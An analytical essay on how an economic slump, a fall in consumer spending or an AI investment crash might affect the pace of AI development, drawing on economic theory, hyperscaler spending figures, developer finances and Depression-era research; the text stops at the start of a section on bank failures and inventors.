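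When prices fall, total spending can drop without any loss of real output. *AI Dark Output*, by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a company that pays an outside provider $10,000 for human resources work, then does the same work itself with $10 of AI. Measured GDP falls by $9,990, though the company has everything it had before. Similarly, in the layoff model, lower demand reduces prices, but the firms still make and sell the same quantity of goods.

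Many critics of the memo correctly pointed out that an economy that produces at least as much as before has the means to keep everyone at least as well off. But debts are fixed in dollars, so cheaper groceries do little for a former human resources manager who owes the same mortgage payment each month on half the income.

In the memo, lost wages turn into a financial crisis. Software companies default on loans that lenders made assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Life insurers hold much of that debt, and regulators force them to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. By mid-2028, investors have begun to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even borrowers with excellent credit have lost their high salaries.

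The mortgage part of the story is weaker than it looks. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent, but the borrowers made down payments of 20 percent, so most could still sell their homes and repay the bank in full. Prices would have to fall much further before lenders took heavy losses. That might happen if many owners had to sell at once and few buyers had secure jobs.

### Slow adoption and expensive compute

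Citadel Securities also doubted that companies would replace workers so quickly. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users find less benefit. Survey data in early 2026 showed no jump in the share of Americans who used AI for work every day, which the firm would have expected if mass layoffs were close. This is a good reason to doubt the memo's dates but a weaker reason to doubt its mechanism, because adoption that starts slowly can still speed up later.

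The price of compute could also protect jobs. Replacing most white-collar work would take far more computing power than AI uses now, and Citadel Securities expected the heavier demand to push up the price of compute. Once AI cost more than a worker for a given task, the employer would keep the worker. In the layoff model, doubling the price of AI from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts automation from 66.5 to 36.5 percent of tasks. It is unclear how long this limit would last, because new data centers add supply and better algorithms reduce the compute each task needs.

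Neither of these limits would do much to slow AI development. If companies adopt AI slowly, the economy avoids a slump caused by job losses, and developers avoid any damage it would have done to them. If compute is expensive because so many companies want it, developers have more customers than they can serve, and they can also use the scarce compute for their own research.

### Government support for spending

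Governments and central banks have standard ways to respond when private spending falls. A central bank cuts interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow money to buy a house or expand a business. The government runs a larger deficit, partly because tax receipts fall and unemployment benefits rise without any new law. It can also send people money directly, as the United States did during the pandemic.

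In the memo, these measures calm lenders but can't repair the labor market, because no interest rate makes an employer prefer a $180,000 product manager to a $200-a-month AI subscription. Lower rates can still create other jobs by raising spending on things such as house building. This stops working if rates reach zero while spending is still too low, or if AI can also do the new jobs.

Direct payments have no such limit, and the cost looks manageable. A rise in unemployment from 4.0 to 10.2 percent would put about 10.5 million more people out of work. If each had lost $80,000 a year, replacing all their pay would cost around $840 billion a year, less than 3 percent of US output. The $80,000 is a rough guess that allows for many well-paid office workers among them. By the memo's own account, the government ran deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic. The cost would be higher if millions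 of others had taken pay cuts, but it could double and still be far below the pandemic figure.

The memo's objection is that the government would be short of money at the wrong time. It mainly taxes wages, and federal receipts in the story are 12 percent below forecast. The government could borrow the difference or have the central bank create it. Borrowing and money creation helped cause inflation after the pandemic, when people had more money to spend on a limited supply of goods. If AI were increasing the supply of goods and services, the same policy would be less likely to raise prices. In the longer term, the government would have to tax profits or AI use more heavily, but companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move their wages.

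Whether politicians would act in time is harder to judge. In the memo, lawmakers are still arguing over payments to displaced workers and a public share in AI profits when unemployment passes 10 percent. The pandemic is a reason for more optimism, since Congress sent money within weeks, but legislators expected that emergency to end. People whose occupations had disappeared might need support for many years, and voters who still had jobs might object to paying for it.

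Citadel Securities argued that a lasting slump in demand would require much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all human labor, no government response, very little new investment and no limit on compute. It expected democratic governments to respond. The list is about right for a permanent collapse, but a recession of two or three years could happen under much weaker conditions, for instance if Congress took 18 months to agree on a plan. A recession that long could matter if AI development is close to running away.

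Support for households could end the recession without reducing automation. In the layoff model, firms automate 66.5 percent of their tasks whether or not people receive a basic income, and the payments let more customers keep buying. The support would therefore also protect the businesses that buy AI, and through them AI developers' revenue.

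## Could the AI industry keep growing if consumers stopped spending?

The AI industry could in principle keep growing without consumer spending, though probably not in the next few years. An economy needs buyers for what it produces, but these can be companies buying machines or governments buying weapons, and both can buy AI. For now, AI developers get their money and supplies from an economy built around household spending, and AI investment is too small to replace that spending.

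An economy without paid workers could still have customers. If a factory runs without workers, the money that used to pay wages goes to whoever owns the factory or sells it the machines, and they can spend it on more machines. Some people make the stronger claim that such an economy would have to stop for lack of customers, but this overlooks that spending.

### Who buys the output

National accounts divide spending on a country's output into four parts, where net exports are exports minus imports:

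output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Suppose output is 100. Households buy 68, companies invest 18, the government buys 17, and imports exceed exports by 3. These proportions are close to those of the American economy. If households cut their spending by a tenth, or 6.8, output stays at 100 only if the other parts rise by a total of 6.8. If investment alone made up the difference, it would have to grow from 18 to 24.8, an increase of 38 percent.

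The equation shows that investment can replace consumption, but not that it will. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so the equation balances even when a carmaker can't sell its cars. The carmaker then cuts production, and output falls to the level of spending.

The people who profit from AI could also consume more, but they may not consume nearly enough. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, with the numbers used earlier, owners would have to spend half of their wage savings in the same sector to make up for workers' lost spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that a dollar of capitalized AI income, roughly the AI profits that owners hold as wealth, adds only 1.6 cents of consumption. That figure comes from a rough calibration, not a measurement. If it is close to right, investment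 or government purchases would have to fill most of the gap.

### Machines that make machines

Economists argued about this more than a century ago. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky started from Karl Marx's diagram of a growing economy, which separates industries that make machines and materials from those that make consumer goods. He concluded that total demand could grow even while total consumption fell, because companies' spending on machines and fuel would replace the spending workers cut. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg quoted this conclusion in *The Accumulation of Capital* to attack it. Tugan-Baranovsky thought crises happened only when industries grew out of proportion to one another.

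In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme example, in which machines replace every worker but one, who keeps them all running. The machines make more machines, along with goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists decide to consume less, the economy uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the mines are empty. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted this might sound like nonsense but insisted it was true.

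Luxemburg asked who all this production was for. Workers can buy only what their wages cover, and capitalists don't consume the profits they reinvest. She called the result an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air" and concluded that capitalism could grow only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants. She also thought Tugan-Baranovsky had proved nothing about real economies. In one of his diagrams, the wage bill fell by 25 percent a year, while in every capitalist country it was rising.

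Bukharin objected that machine-making cannot stay separate from consumption forever. A machine shop buys coal and iron, but many of its machines go to businesses such as textile mills, which then make more cloth and have to sell it. He wrote that if coal and iron only ever produced more coal and iron, the last worker might as well sit idle all day.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki later found a mistake in each argument. Kalecki (1971) agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that companies would happily make steel just to make more steel if it was profitable, because they produce for profit and not to meet people's needs. But Tugan-Baranovsky had shown only that enough investment could replace consumption, and had given no reason why companies would invest that much. Luxemburg wrote as if capitalists decided together whether investment had a purpose. Kalecki replied that capitalists "certainly do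 not invest as a class", since each company invests when it expects a profit for itself.

Kalecki showed how fragile such growth is by imagining an economy whose stock of buildings and machines grows by 4 percent a year while another 3 percent wears out. Companies therefore invest 7 percent of the stock each year, and they sell everything they produce. Suppose they become slightly more cautious and invest 6 percent. Investment has fallen by a seventh, so machine makers lay off workers, and profits and wages eventually fall by a seventh too. With sales down, companies no longer want to invest even 6 percent. He saw no reason why the economy should return to its old growth rate by itself.

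Kalecki thought new technology could keep investment going, because companies that adopt it expect an advantage over those that invested earlier. Government orders, especially for arms, could help too, provided the government paid for them by borrowing or by taxing profits. If it taxed workers instead, they would cut their spending by as much as the government added.

His account fits AI better than Tugan-Baranovsky's or Luxemburg's. To build a data center, a company only needs to expect that somebody will pay for the computing, and it doesn't need to know who will eventually consume the output of an automated economy. Its expectation of being paid can survive a fall in consumption, but it might not.

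### Growth without workers

Modern growth models make Tugan-Baranovsky's example less strange. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what would happen if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Suppose such machines produce goods worth 30 percent of their own value each year, after repairs. If the owners consume a third of this and turn the rest into machines, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in less than four years, without anyone earning a wage.

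Trammell and Korinek found that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and reduce labor's share of income. Automating research alone would speed up these changes but might not be enough to cause them.

Growth could continue whether wages rise or fall. Which happens depends partly on how scarce natural resources become. If labor's share of income dropped from two-thirds to a tenth while output grew tenfold, workers' total earnings would rise by 50 percent. If output only doubled, their earnings would fall by 70 percent.

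Households could also keep spending without wages if the government gave them money. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz examined a case in which machines come to dominate human labor. They found that under plausible conditions the government could compensate people who lost out by using taxes that don't discourage production. But such an economy can grow even without this compensation, so a collapse in ordinary people's incomes would not by itself stop its growth.

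Workers help pay for automation today because some of their savings end up in company shares and bonds. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models when automation could continue without workers' savings. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point when the savings of people who own machines and AI cover the full cost of maintaining and extending automation.

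In an economy with an output of 100, owners of buildings and machines might receive 30, owners of AI 7, and workers 63. If owners save 40 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent, owners save 14.8 and workers save 6.3, for a total of 21.1. That would cover continued automation costing 20 a year, but the owners' savings alone would not. A sharp fall in wages at this stage could therefore leave too little money for automation, unless the owners' income rose enough to compensate.

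Now suppose AI takes over more work, so that its owners and workers each receive 35. The owners save 26, which pays for automation with no help from workers. Even if output fell to 90 and everyone's share stayed the same, the owners would still save 23.4. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can become more self-sufficient even as it shrinks the economy, because it moves income to people whose savings pay for more automation.

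But breakaway may not last. In the basic version of the model, automating another 1 percent of all tasks costs twice as much when AI already does 80 percent of them as when it does 60 percent. Savings have to keep up with this rising cost, or automation will slow.

Breakaway can also happen while people still have jobs. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks and a typical job has five essential tasks drawn at random, about 41 percent of jobs still include at least one task that needs a person. Total pay can then shrink because there are fewer jobs, even while pay rises in those that remain.

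These results do not solve Kalecki's problem. In Edhan and Hellman's model, everything the economy produces is sold, so workers affect automation through their saving but not through their spending. The model can show when owners would have enough money to keep automating, but not whether frightened owners would spend it on data centers or leave it in the bank.

### What the AI industry needs today

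AI cannot yet build its own data centers. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek estimated that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy. The rest involves some physical work, so AI would need capable robots to take it over. Until such robots exist, AI developers depend on electricians, power plants and chip factories, and on the many ordinary companies that supply them.

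Korinek expects the economy to eventually produce whatever the people with the income want to buy. If most income went to a few multi-trillionaires, production would shift toward what they want. But a factory that makes family cars can't quickly switch to making something else, and he considers a recession during the transition a real concern.

Such a recession would hurt AI developers even though few households buy much AI. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and companies advertise less when people stop shopping.

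Some effects of lower consumer spending would help AI developers. If people bought fewer cars and houses, more steel, electricity and construction workers would be available for data centers, probably at lower prices. A developer that still had money could build more with it.

AI investment is much too small to make up for a large fall in consumption. American households spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a 10 percent fall would remove about $2.1 trillion. That is nearly three times the $725 billion or so of capital expenditure that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 after their first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware. Even a 3.5 percent fall would remove about as much demand as all their planned spending adds. To make up for a 10 percent fall, the four companies would have to almost quadruple their spending, to about $2.8 trillion, while their own revenue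 was under pressure. Much of the extra money would go to imported chips, which add to output in Taiwan rather than the United States.

The government could more easily replace the missing $2.1 trillion, which is about 7 percent of US output and less than half the size of the pandemic deficits that Citrini Research's memo cites.

The four companies' planned spending is between 2 and 3 percent of US output, which is too little to save the economy from a collapse in consumer spending. But even if such a collapse shrank the economy by a tenth, there would still be enough workers and materials to build every data center the companies planned, as long as someone paid for them.

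### When a consumer collapse would stop the industry

A collapse in consumer spending would be most likely to halt the AI industry if it came soon and governments did little. Korinek points out that AI systems don't yet pay for themselves. If households cut back sharply, advertising and cloud revenue fell, and investors decided that AI would never make a profit, developers would run short of money while they still had to buy nearly everything from other people. Construction would stop first, but research could continue for a while on existing chips.

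The industry would probably survive a collapse in consumer spending if the government supported household incomes or bought AI. It could also survive if employers kept buying AI to cut costs and investors took this as a sign that the technology worked. Developers might then grow more slowly than planned, but they would not have to stop.

Once AI and robots can build and run most of what the AI industry uses, its growth will depend much less on consumer spending. Owners could then reinvest the output directly and expand even if household spending fell permanently. They would still need land, energy, raw materials and governments that let them continue.

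Developers have to get from the first situation to the last without losing their funding. Korinek said that the resources used to train the leading models had roughly tripled every year for about 15 years, and that nobody could finance this indefinitely because the cost would eventually exceed the size of the whole economy. For him, one of the big questions is whether AI will begin to improve itself before that growth becomes too expensive. A collapse in consumer spending would make money scarce sooner, so developers would be more likely to run short before reaching the last situation.

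## How much would a fall in investment delay AI progress?

A fall in investment would probably delay AI progress by months, or by a year or two at worst, unless investment never recovered. If compute stopped growing for two years, progress would fall behind by roughly 12 to 18 months, because researchers would still improve algorithms. Even a crash is unlikely to stop compute from growing, because the companies that buy most of the chips can pay for much of their spending from their own earnings.

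### Who pays for frontier AI

Most of the money passes through four companies, often called hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026. They use some of the resulting computing power themselves and rent out the rest to customers including Anthropic.

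Until recently, these companies could pay for all of this investment from their ordinary business. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was only $1.3 billion, according to *They Spent a Fortune on Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net. Cash from operations had grown by 24 percent, to $498 billion, but investment had grown by 93 percent.

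By the third quarter, three of the four companies were spending more than they took in. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was -$33.5 billion at Amazon, -$9.1 billion at Alphabet, -$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to Finance.ua's *Tech Giants Lost $900 Billion in Value Because of AI*, which cites the Financial Times.

The companies have filled the gap partly with money they used to give shareholders. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. The four companies and the software firm Oracle also sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big Tech, Record Profits but Wall Street Trembles*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta planned to raise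 up to $95 billion more by selling new shares.

Some of the borrowing is hard to see. Meta kept $27 billion of debt for one data center off its balance sheet. Data centers also get private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks. The researcher Asad Ramzanali told The Capitol Forum that he had seen estimates of more than $100 billion for this lending, but warned that it is difficult to measure.

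### Which developers need outside money

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could keep developing AI even if nobody would lend to them or buy their shares. If each of the four hyperscalers had limited its third-quarter capital expenditure to what its operations brought in, Amazon would have spent 44 percent less, Alphabet 18 percent less and Meta 6 percent less. Microsoft would not have had to cut anything. Together they would have spent about $162 billion instead of $207 billion, still 43 percent more than they spent a year earlier.

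Hyperscalers will need outside money more in 2027. Bank of America estimates that their capital expenditure could reach $1,163 billion that year, about $163 billion more than their cash from operations. Without outside money, they would have to spend about 14 percent less than planned, which would still be more than in 2026. This assumes that their other businesses earn as much as expected, which they might not in a recession.

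Anthropic has no such businesses to fall back on. It depends on money from customers and investors, and for now it has plenty from both. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in that half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. At that rate, the $122 billion alone would cover almost seven years of this spending.

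But Anthropic has promised to buy much more. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent ($441 billion). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Suppose the $441 billion comes due evenly over seven years, or $63 billion a year. In the second quarter, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion, and its annualized costs other than compute were about $20 billion. If revenue stopped growing and investors provided no more money, Anthropic would lose about $37 billion a year, and its savings would last a little over three years. It could therefore survive a short crash, but not several years of flat revenue.

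OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so there is no comparable public prospectus showing how fast it uses up cash. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, looks more exposed. It planned to more than triple its investment, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, which makes it heavily dependent on investors' confidence. It has also agreed to lease $40 billion of chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo.

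### From falling shares to falling investment

Share prices can fall a long way without changing what companies spend. When one investor sells Alphabet shares to another at a lower price, Alphabet loses no cash. Its shares fell about 10 percent on October 28 after it published its results, according to Arab48's *Alphabet Spends $51.4 Billion in a Single Quarter* (2026). Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, nevertheless said capital expenditure would rise considerably in 2027. The other hyperscalers barely changed their plans in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026 by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it lacked money.

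Prices kept falling after that. The economist Paul Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that by November 8, hyperscalers' shares were 27 percent below their peak and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared.

A lower share price hurts a company directly when it needs to sell new shares. In late October, Reuters reported that some unnamed investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. To raise $100 billion, Anthropic would have to sell 5 percent of the company at the higher value and 6.7 percent at the lower one. That difference would hardly stop it, but at a value of $200 billion it would have to sell half the company, and would probably settle for less money.

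Lenders can force companies to cut investment faster, because a company that can't replace an old loan with a new one has to repay it with money it had meant to spend on chips. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, once thought AI shares could crash without much effect on investment, partly because hyperscalers' revenues don't swing much with the economy. He later found this less plausible, because capital expenditure had grown relative to revenue and companies were buying more of their compute with debt.

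The companies also depend on one another. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, they would lose the value of their stakes and a large customer, and might build fewer data centers.

A recession is probably the greatest threat to the hyperscalers' investment. Alphabet earned about $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter. If a recession cut that by a fifth, Alphabet would lose about $16 billion a quarter on top of its existing shortfall of $9 billion. It would then have to cover about $25 billion a quarter through savings, borrowing or cuts, equivalent to nearly half of its capital expenditure.

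### Would a burst bubble cause a recession?

An AI bubble is a period when investors pay much more for AI companies than their future profits can justify. Krugman discussed whether AI is in one on November 12, 2026, with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Presidents Biden and Obama, respectively.

Bernstein and Ryan Cummings study whether AI is a bubble, and Bernstein thought it probably was. In the transcript that Krugman (2026) published in *Bubbel Trubbel*, he said the industry had invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and planned to invest about $6 trillion through 2030. He put its revenue at just under $300 billion and estimated that it needed $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the spending.

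A rough calculation supports him. If equipment worth $6 trillion lasts six years, companies have to recover $1 trillion a year just to replace it. A return of 10 percent adds $600 billion, and they still have to pay for electricity and staff. But they don't need that revenue yet. If the industry's annual revenue is $300 billion, reaching $2 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030 would take growth of about 60 to 80 percent a year. That is ambitious, but some parts of the industry are growing fast enough. Google's cloud revenue grew by 103 percent in the year to the third quarter, though Amazon's grew by 39 percent.

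Furman doubted that developers would keep the profits even if people used AI everywhere. Customers can switch easily between Claude and ChatGPT, and as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes. But he was wary of his own judgment, because he had called Tesla a bubble in 2017 and its shares had since risen by about 2,000 percent. Even a small chance that Anthropic comes to dominate the economy could also justify the price of its shares, even if Bernstein's pessimism is 80 or 90 percent likely to be correct.

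Krugman was unsure too. He noted that the internet was hugely important, but the companies that spent most on it captured little of the gain. He also saw none of the popular excitement he remembered from the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports.

Furman and Krugman question who profits from AI, not whether it works. If they are right, a crash could interrupt research that was going well.

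The three economists also differed about the damage. Krugman thought a burst bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, probably worse than the slump after the dot-com boom, with high unemployment for several years. Bernstein and his co-author argued in the New York Times that the damage could be considerably worse than the dot-com crash, because both the investment and the rise in share values are larger. Bernstein summarized that argument in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*.

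Furman pointed out that stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. He estimated that about 75 percent of data center investment goes to imports. Krugman concluded that Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the effects of any fall in that investment.

They agreed that the main danger to the American economy is the wealth effect, in which people spend less when their shares lose value. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) reports J.P. Morgan's finding that 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since early 2024. If AI shares lost $10 trillion in value and their owners cut spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, household spending would fall by $300 billion, or about 1.4 percent.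 That could cause a mild recession in an already weak economy, but not a collapse.

A deeper recession would probably need a debt crisis as well. When share prices fall, borrowers still owe the same amount, and lenders who take losses lend less to everyone else. Bernstein worried that nobody could see clearly how much AI companies had borrowed or how much they were financing one another. He had been less concerned about debt when he first wrote about the bubble in October 2025.

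A recession might also increase demand for AI, even as developers found it harder to raise money. Planet Money describes studies suggesting that firms often replace workers with technology during recessions. Furman was terrified that firms would never rehire the people they laid off.

### Calculating the delay

We can estimate how long a fall in investment would delay AI progress by starting from growth in a normal year. If compute grows fivefold in a normal year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, then effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold.

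Now suppose a crash freezes compute for two years while efficiency keeps tripling. Over those two years, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Before the crash, that much growth would have taken:

ln 9 / ln 15 = 0.81 years, or about 10 months

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplicative growth into a sum. The industry has taken 24 months to make 10 months of progress, so it is 14 months behind.

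The table shows the delay after two years under different assumptions. In the last column, compute normally only triples each year. Efficiency normally triples each year in both cases.

| What happens in each of the two years | Delay if compute normally grows 5 times a year | Delay if compute normally grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is frozen, efficiency doubles | 18 months | 16 months |
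| Compute is frozen, efficiency triples | 14 months | 12 months |
| Compute is frozen, efficiency grows 5 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| Compute grows by half, efficiency triples | 11 months | 8 months |
| Compute doubles, efficiency triples | 8 months | 4 months |

A complete freeze is an extreme case. If investment halved, companies would keep the chips they already have and add half as many new ones. Half of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending would be about $365 billion, which would add roughly a third to the more than $1 trillion the industry has invested since 2024. Because newer chips do more work per dollar, compute might still grow by something like half in a year. Bernstein said chips wear out after five to six years, so few of those bought since 2024 will need replacing before 2029.

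Data centers also take time to build. Todd noted that past investment has already determined much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut in capital expenditure might take a couple of years to have its effect. By then, investment might have recovered. A single developer could still run short of compute much sooner if it could no longer afford to rent other companies' finished data centers.

The delay would be much longer if growth never recovered. If effective compute only tripled each year from then on, progress that used to take one year would take about two and a half. A model that developers would have built in three years would take more than seven. A long period of cautious investment could therefore slow AI more than a dramatic crash followed by a quick recovery.

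### How reliable are the growth rates?

Fivefold annual growth in compute is probably too high for the whole industry. The hyperscalers nearly doubled their investment in the past year. For compute to grow fivefold, each dollar would also have to buy about 2.6 times as much computing as the year before, and chips don't usually improve that fast. One developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips or by putting more of them into a single training run, but it can't do so forever.

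Other estimates are closer to 3 times a year, including Korinek's for the resources used to train leading models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gave an optimistic projection that models in 2031 would have 200 to 400 times as much compute as current ones, which is growth of about 3 times a year over five years.

The same commenter thought a bubble might leave compute in 2031 up to 3 times lower than projected. If compute and efficiency both normally triple each year, effective compute grows ninefold each year, and a threefold shortfall would put it six months behind. This estimate rests on one person's guess on a forum, but it is close to the table's figure for a partial fall in investment.

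Efficiency is harder to check because developers keep their methods secret. A freeze would probably slow efficiency gains too, because researchers would be short of chips for experiments. That makes the row where efficiency only doubles more plausible than it first appears.

AI could instead speed up efficiency growth by doing more of the research itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that its models improve their successors. If this raised efficiency growth from 3-fold to 5-fold a year, a two-year investment freeze would delay progress by at most 10 months. If efficiency grew 15-fold a year, the freeze would cause no delay. A fall in investment would therefore delay progress less as AI gets better at research, unless the research needs more compute than developers have.

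The calculation also counts every fifteenfold rise in effective compute as the same amount of progress. Each rise could instead bring less improvement than the last, or one more could be enough for a model to take over most research. The months in the table are therefore a guide to the length of the delay and don't predict when a particular ability will arrive.

### Chips and researchers after a crash

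If a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell its chips or rent them out, possibly to another developer. A crash might even give a surviving developer more compute. Suppose it cuts its compute budget from $10 billion to $6 billion, but rental prices halve because so many other customers have gone. It can then rent 20 percent more compute than before.

A fall in prices doesn't increase the industry's total compute, so any compute one developer gains comes from others using less. But runaway development depends less on that total than on how much compute the leading developers can use for research, which could grow even while the industry invested less.

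But cheap chips would not always be a sign of danger. In an October 2025 post, *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, Mowshowitz wrote that if today's chips were almost worthless by 2028, either new chips would have become so plentiful that developers could expand as fast as they could get electricity, or AI would have turned out to have few uses. He thought neither likely. Older chips stay useful as long as demand exceeds supply, and the price of renting them was rising at the time.

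Research teams are easier to lose than chips. When a developer fails, its researchers may spend months looking for work, and people who knew how to run a large training project together may end up at different companies. Rivals with money would hire many of them, and Google or Meta could do so even if investors deserted smaller developers. The researchers would bring their former employer's methods, which could help the surviving companies catch up with each other. Progress would slow more if many people left AI, or if students stopped entering the field because jobs had disappeared.

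### How much do forecasters expect a crash to matter?

Todd expected a crash in AI shares to cause "a modest lengthening of AI timelines" (estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive), because less money would be available and start-ups without revenue might fail. He also noted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 60 percent of its share value in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same year, so AI can progress quickly even when AI shares fall steeply.

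Todd thought that a 50 percent fall in AI share prices might lead him to expect powerful AI a couple of years later. That is longer than the delay calculated above for a complete two-year freeze in compute, but the calculation covers only the delay that the freeze itself would cause. Todd pointed out that a crash could also be evidence that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than investors had expected, which would be a reason to expect powerful AI later even if the crash slowed no research.

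Mowshowitz expected an even smaller delay. He gave about a 25 percent chance that within the next few years the Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, would fall by 20 percent and stay down for six months. He thought most such falls would have little lasting effect, although they would "presumably slow down progress slightly". He allowed for exceptions if prices fell because AI had stopped improving, competition had removed the profits, or the whole economy was in trouble.

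A reader quoted his view that a crisis would have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence arrives, and asked how this could be true, since short timelines seem to assume that developers can keep raising huge sums to build data centers and pay people to produce training data. A frightened investor might turn down even a sound investment because other investors would consider it irresponsible. Another reader replied that the American or Chinese government could pay instead.

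One of Todd's readers took the same objection further, arguing that AI progress depends on rapid growth in investment and in the number of people entering the field, and that a crash could stop both. Slower progress would make investors more cautious, which would slow progress again. The reader found this spiral less likely after Todd explained how much growth in compute was already secured by past investment.

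Todd's reply is convincing for the next two years or so, when developers will mostly use data centers already built or under construction. It is weaker for forecasts that put powerful AI in the 2030s. Progress by then would depend on money not yet committed, and several years of low investment could delay that progress substantially. Mowshowitz is probably right about an ordinary fall in share prices, but his readers' objection holds if a crash also drives away lenders and reduces the hyperscalers' own earnings.

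## What did past economic crises do to technology?

Past economic crises usually delayed technologies by a few years and seldom stopped them. The longest interruptions came when a government that paid for nearly all the research stopped paying, or when a technology needed enormous projects and buyers lost interest. In most of those cases the economic shock was only part of the cause.

A crisis can reduce invention (the research that produces new technology) or deployment (the building and use of existing technology). It can also wipe out investors while both continue.

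### Research during the Great Depression

The American economy shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment reached about 25 percent. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) cites figures showing that manufacturers nonetheless employed 73 percent more research scientists and engineers in 1933 than in 1929, while employment in other occupations collapsed. The number of these researchers then rose from 10,918 to 27,777 by 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 research labs a year from 1929 to 1936, up from 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. DuPont's chemists invented nylon in these years, and several historians' counts of major inventions peak in the 1930s.

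Field argued that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. His main evidence is total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. When output grows faster than both, economists attribute most of the difference to better technology and organization. He calculated that total factor productivity grew 2.27 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.97 percent in the 1920s and 1.51 percent from 1941 to 1948.

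The result depends on the choice of years. Productivity looks worse in a slump, when factories are partly idle, so a fair comparison starts and ends in years with similar unemployment. The economist John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had compared 1929 with 1937, when 14.3 percent of workers were still unemployed, and found growth of only 1.6 percent a year. Field ended his comparison in 1941, when unemployment was 9.9 percent. Military spending had reached about 5 percent of output by then, but he thought companies had not had time to learn much from war production.

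Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, objected that Field had credited technology with gains that came from better-educated workers. After correcting for education, they estimated that productivity grew 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973. They therefore rejected the claim that productivity grew fastest in the 1930s.

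The correction is convincing, but even with it, productivity growth during the Depression was similar to that of the postwar boom. At the corrected rate, the same labor and capital would have produced 25 percent more in 1941 than in 1929, compared with 31 percent more at Field's rate.

Neither estimate shows that the Depression caused this progress. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, gives three main reasons: factories finished switching to electric motors, companies did more research, and governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports. Factories had made most of the switch to electricity in the 1920s, so some of the gain came from deploying older inventions. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, found that manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast as it had in the 1920s. The Depression may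 therefore have slowed the industries that did much of the research, though it didn't stop them.

### Bank failures and inventors

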